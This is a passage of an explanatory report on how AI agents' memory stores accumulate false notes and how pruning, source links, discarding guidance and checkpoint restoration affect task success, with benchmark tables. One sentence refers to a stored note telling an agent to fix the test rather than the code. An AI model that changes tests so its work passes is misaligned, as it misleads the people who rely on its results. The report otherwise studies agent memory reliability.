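| Grader | Deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
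|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | None | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Right answer | By use | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Right answer | By score | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Language model | None | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Language model | By use | 30.3% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
| Language model | By score | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |

Deleting records based on use shrank the stores by 60% to 85% and changed accuracy by less than two points. Deleting them based on score helped all three agents when the grader had the right answers, but made two of the three worse when the grader was a language model. The network agent lost more than seven points even though its store ended slightly larger than without deletion, so the rule must have removed useful records.

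With the reliable grader, the deleted records tended to be poor examples, whose tasks looked like the new ones but whose stored solutions differed from what the agent then produced. The improvement did not come mainly from removing errors, because the grader had already kept most wrong solutions out of the store. The experiment therefore shows that pruning can improve a store, but it does not show that pruning can clean up one full of false notes.

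Pruning may also make little difference. In *Speculate with Memory* (2026), filtering out duplicate and apparently unhelpful records at retrieval raised ALFWorld accuracy only from 40.0% to 40.4%. The paper attributes this to the small stores, whose few hundred records did not yet include enough duplicates to matter, and to the filter, which sometimes suppressed useful records.

### How pruning removes true notes

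A use rule is most likely to delete notes that are rarely needed. Suppose a prohibition applies to one task in 200, and the rule deletes any note that goes unused for 100 tasks. The prohibition has a 61% chance of being deleted at the first check and an 84% chance of being deleted by the second. A false note about an everyday task stays because the agent keeps using it.

A score rule can delete useful notes and keep harmful ones, because a note's average score also depends on how hard the tasks are. With a 50% threshold, the rule would delete a note that raises success on a difficult kind of task from 20% to 30%, but keep one that lowers success on easy tasks from 95% to 85%. To judge a note fairly, the operator would have to compare results on the same tasks with and without it, which takes many more runs.

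*Let Them Sleep* (2026) describes a case of this kind. In its three studies, a smaller pruned store outperformed a larger unpruned one. But in one long conversation, where the agent's natural error rate was 35%, the system ran 21 pruning passes, deleted 43% of the store and finished 19.5 points below the baseline. The paper attributes this to the assumption that a note involved in a failure must have caused it, which holds when the note is out of date but not when the task is hard. Archiving older notes also did harm when later questions were about how things used to be. A contradiction rule carries the same risk, because it deletes the true note if the newer one is false.

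Even a fairly accurate pruning rule can delete more true notes than false ones if most notes are true. In a store of 95 true notes and 5 false ones, a rule that deletes 80% of the false notes and 10% of the true ones would remove 4 false notes and 9 or 10 true ones.

AutoRefine, a published method that maintains agents' notes, combines score and use. Wang and colleagues adapted it for their comparison of memory designs. In their version, a note's score is

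(successes / uses) × ln(1 + uses)

Every second round, the system deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the notes that the agent has used at least three times. The scoring formula favours frequently used notes over reliable ones. A note used three times with three successes scores 1.39, while a note used 30 times with 15 successes scores 1.72.

On three benchmarks with Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-Coder-Next, AutoRefine did better than a plain store of notes in one of the six settings, equally well in one and worse in four. Across these two models and a third, Gemma 4, AutoRefine averaged 46.7% and the plain store 49.0%. The adapted version of AutoRefine also retrieved and wrote notes differently from the plain store, so pruning may not be what lowered the scores.

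### What a deleted note leaves behind

Deleting a false note may not stop its error from being reproduced, because the records and later notes it shaped remain. Copies of the note can also survive. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) points out that some systems keep the same information as raw conversation turns, extracted facts and compressed notes.

A more thorough clean-up requires knowing where each note came from. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, each record lists the notes the agent had in view during the task. A new note's parents are all the notes listed in the records it was derived from. An operator could use these lists to delete a false note together with its descendants.

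However, many agents load their whole memory file into every session, so everything such an agent writes after an error counts as a descendant of that error. Deleting all the descendants would amount to restoring a checkpoint from before the error.

### Keeping the raw records

Pruning is less risky if the operator can rebuild a deleted note from the raw records. Some researchers go further and let the agent work from the records directly.

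Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of managing memory in their puzzle experiment. Under forced consolidation, the model had to turn its records into notes every round, and no records carried over. Under free choice, it could keep, delete or consolidate each record. Under the third policy, it could only keep or delete records.

Given the choice between records and notes, the model mostly kept records and wrote few notes. It quickly reached the limit on records, whether that was 50 or 100. Managing records alone worked at least as well as free choice. When the researchers hid the records from a free-choice agent at test time, its accuracy fell to the level of an agent without memory. Hiding the notes instead lowered its accuracy by only a few points.

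The advantage of free choice over forced consolidation is less certain. According to the paper's abstract, free choice doubled accuracy, but across ten repeated runs it scored higher in only three of nine comparisons. The evidence that raw records help is stronger. Raw solutions, whether in code or ordinary language, nearly doubled GPT-5.4's accuracy compared with no memory, and accuracy didn't decline in either format as more records were added.

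Raw records also did well on household tasks. In four repeats on ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 91% of tasks with all the records, which were lightly summarised, and 57% to 75% with notes from three published systems. Pruning lowered the score to 82% when a model chose which records to keep as they arrived. On AppWorld, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% with notes from one of these systems and at most 70% with records.

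### Writing guidance and discarding it

An agent that works only from records has to find the lesson in them each time. Wang and colleagues' design, Anti-Persistence, has a model write a lesson for each task and then discards it. The system permanently stores only the records of past tasks and a log of how well each way of using them worked.

For each new task, the system first looks up as many as ten similar attempts in the log. It uses them to choose among four options:

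- show the agent the records as they are;
- extract patterns of action from successful attempts;
- write an overall strategy from successful attempts;
- write warnings from failed attempts.

Each option's score is its average past reward, weighted towards similar and recent tasks, plus a bonus of 0.5 × √(ln N / n). N is the number of past attempts the system looked up, and n is the number of those that used the option. With ten attempts, an option used twice gets a bonus of 0.54 and one used four times gets 0.38, so the system keeps testing options it has rarely used. The reward is slightly lower when the system had to write guidance, because that takes an extra call to the model.

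The system then retrieves the records, usually no more than five, and a model writes the guidance. In the paper's invented example, the task is to heat an egg. Three earlier attempts with other objects failed, one because the agent tried to heat a tomato it was not holding. The guidance therefore includes a warning to pick up the object first. After the task, the system stores the record of heating the egg and deletes the warning.

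Wang and colleagues ran ten rounds of 50 training tasks in each of nine settings and tested the agents on other tasks. The agents averaged 59.9% with Anti-Persistence, 53.5% with stored records alone, 49.0% with stored notes alone, and 49.3% with both records and notes. Adding notes to the records lowered the average by about four points.

Those averages do not show that discarding the guidance caused the improvement, because Anti-Persistence also chooses how to use its records. A separate test compared versions that differed only in whether the system discarded the guidance or stored it for later tasks:

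| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding was better in all four cases, but the difference was much smaller for Qwen3-Coder-Next, the stronger model, and the study included no frontier models. The study measured task success, not the number of false notes. Stored guidance takes up space in a limited prompt, so even true guidance could lower task success.

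Checking notes before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 reviewed each new note, a notes-only agent's success rate on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved notes to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

With this design, no note in a lineage can degrade through a hundred rewrites, because the guidance is always one step from the records. Liu's chain of agents likewise did much better when the writer of each note could consult every earlier record. The design averaged 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for stored records alone, although that count ignores how much text each call processes.

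The records grow without limit, however. Each agent in the experiment gathered 500 training records, and a lineage that worked for years would have far more. Reading more of them at once can reduce performance. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 96.0% of ALFWorld tasks with five records and 91.3% with ten. The agent therefore depends on search to find the right few, but in Zhu and colleagues' simulated conversations, search over raw history got much worse as similar facts accumulated.

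Records can also contain mistakes that the agent made under earlier guidance, and Anti-Persistence could use those mistakes as patterns to imitate if the task counted as a success. Discarding all guidance also loses sound lessons, which a model then has to work out again each time.

### Linking each note to its source

WikiTrace, a system from November 2026, keeps its notes but links each one to the record it came from. Lee, Choi and colleagues developed it after studying how memory makes agents fail (*Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, 2026). They collected 355 failures on tasks that the same agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one to find where they diverged.

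It traced 52% of the failures to a note the agent had followed. The note was wrong in 20% of all failures. In the other note-related failures, the agent applied a sound note in the wrong situation, misused it or overlooked a better one. One wrong note claimed that a household task was complete once an object sat beside a lit lamp, though the record behind the note contradicted this. The remaining 48% of failures had no visible link to memory. The judging model inferred these labels from the agent's reasoning, so the percentages are approximate.

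WikiTrace stores a short lesson, a summary of why the original attempt succeeded or failed, and the full record. The agent starts with all the lessons in view. It is instructed to open the full record when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt, and whenever an action fails. In one case, a lesson from a failed attempt at a Minecraft crafting task wrongly ruled out a procedure. The agent opened the record of a successful attempt, saw that the procedure worked and completed the task. With the same lessons but no records, the agent followed the mistaken lesson and failed.

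On eight sets of tasks, the average success rate was 79.5% without memory, 87.0% with unlinked lessons and 90.2% with linked ones. Lee and colleagues also measured regressions, the share of tasks that the agent normally solved without memory but failed with it. The regression rate was 6.5% with unlinked lessons and 4.5% with linked ones. Rerunning the agent without memory gave a rate of 9.7%, so many such failures happen by chance, and even unlinked lessons did not increase them overall. Failures due specifically to wrong or misplaced notes fell from 26 to 13. Linked lessons cost 1.17 times as much to use.

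A link to the source record might have helped with the note about fixing the test rather than the code, because the record would have shown that the code was read-only. But agents have to doubt a note before they check its source, and they opened a source in only 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. The source can also be misleading, or missing if the program deletes old transcripts. If the note has disappeared, so has its link, although WikiTrace partly compensates by listing the three most similar past tasks.

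Lee and colleagues built each memory once, using 38 to 54 training tasks, and never changed it afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether links would keep errors from accumulating over many generations of updates.

### Restoring an earlier version

When an operator can't tell which notes are wrong, the remaining option is to restore a checkpoint from before the errors began. Because a checkpoint is an exact copy of an earlier memory store, restoring it reverses every click of the ratchet since it was saved. A clonal animal can't do this for itself because it has no stored copy of an earlier genome.

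*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the complete store after every change. To restore a version, the system loads the saved copy and makes the agent read only from it. This reverses changes to memory but not to anything outside it. For example, a restored agent would have no note of emails it sent after the checkpoint and might send them again.

Instructing an agent to ignore what it has learned since a certain point is a poor substitute for restoring a checkpoint from that point. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answers about the earlier state scored 36.1% after a restoration, but 19.3% when the model saw the whole history and was told to disregard the later part.

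Choosing the right version is harder than loading it. ChronoMem takes a plain-language request, such as to go back to before a particular update, and searches short descriptions of each change. On one benchmark, its first choice was correct only 20.5% of the time, and the right version was among its top five 38.9% of the time. On the other benchmark, the paper gives the first-choice figure as 33.4% in one place and 39.4% in another.

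ChronoMem deletes all later versions when it restores an earlier one, so restoring the wrong version can lose useful memories. Forking the old version and keeping the current store would be safer. The operator could then compare the two and merge the better parts of each, as with any ancestor.

An operator who knows what the error is can find when it entered fairly easily by searching the saved versions, because the notes are text. The search will show when a false sentence first appeared or when a prohibition was last present. If only a test of the agent's behaviour can reveal the error, the operator can test the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Ten tests are enough for 1,000 versions, provided that the error stayed once it entered and the test is reliable.

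Restoration also discards what the agent has learned since the checkpoint. Suppose a lineage gains three useful notes and 0.2 errors per generation. Going back ten generations removes two errors on average, along with 30 useful notes. An operator who knows which detail is missing would do better to copy the note containing it from the old version and leave the rest of the store unchanged.

Routine restoration slows a ratchet only as far as the operator can detect errors. Suppose an inspection at the end of each generation finds half of the new errors, and the operator goes back one generation whenever it finds any. With U = 0.2, the operator would discard about one generation in ten. After 100 attempts, the lineage would carry about 9 errors instead of 20, assuming that no one corrects the rest and they do not reproduce. The total would still rise, because every accepted checkpoint includes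 the errors that the inspection missed.

The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more later changes are lost by restoring a version from before it, and eventually no such version may be left. Anthropic's Managed Agents guarantees to keep old versions of a note for only 30 days. If a summary drops a prohibition that matters once a year, the last version containing it could be deleted long before anyone notices the omission.
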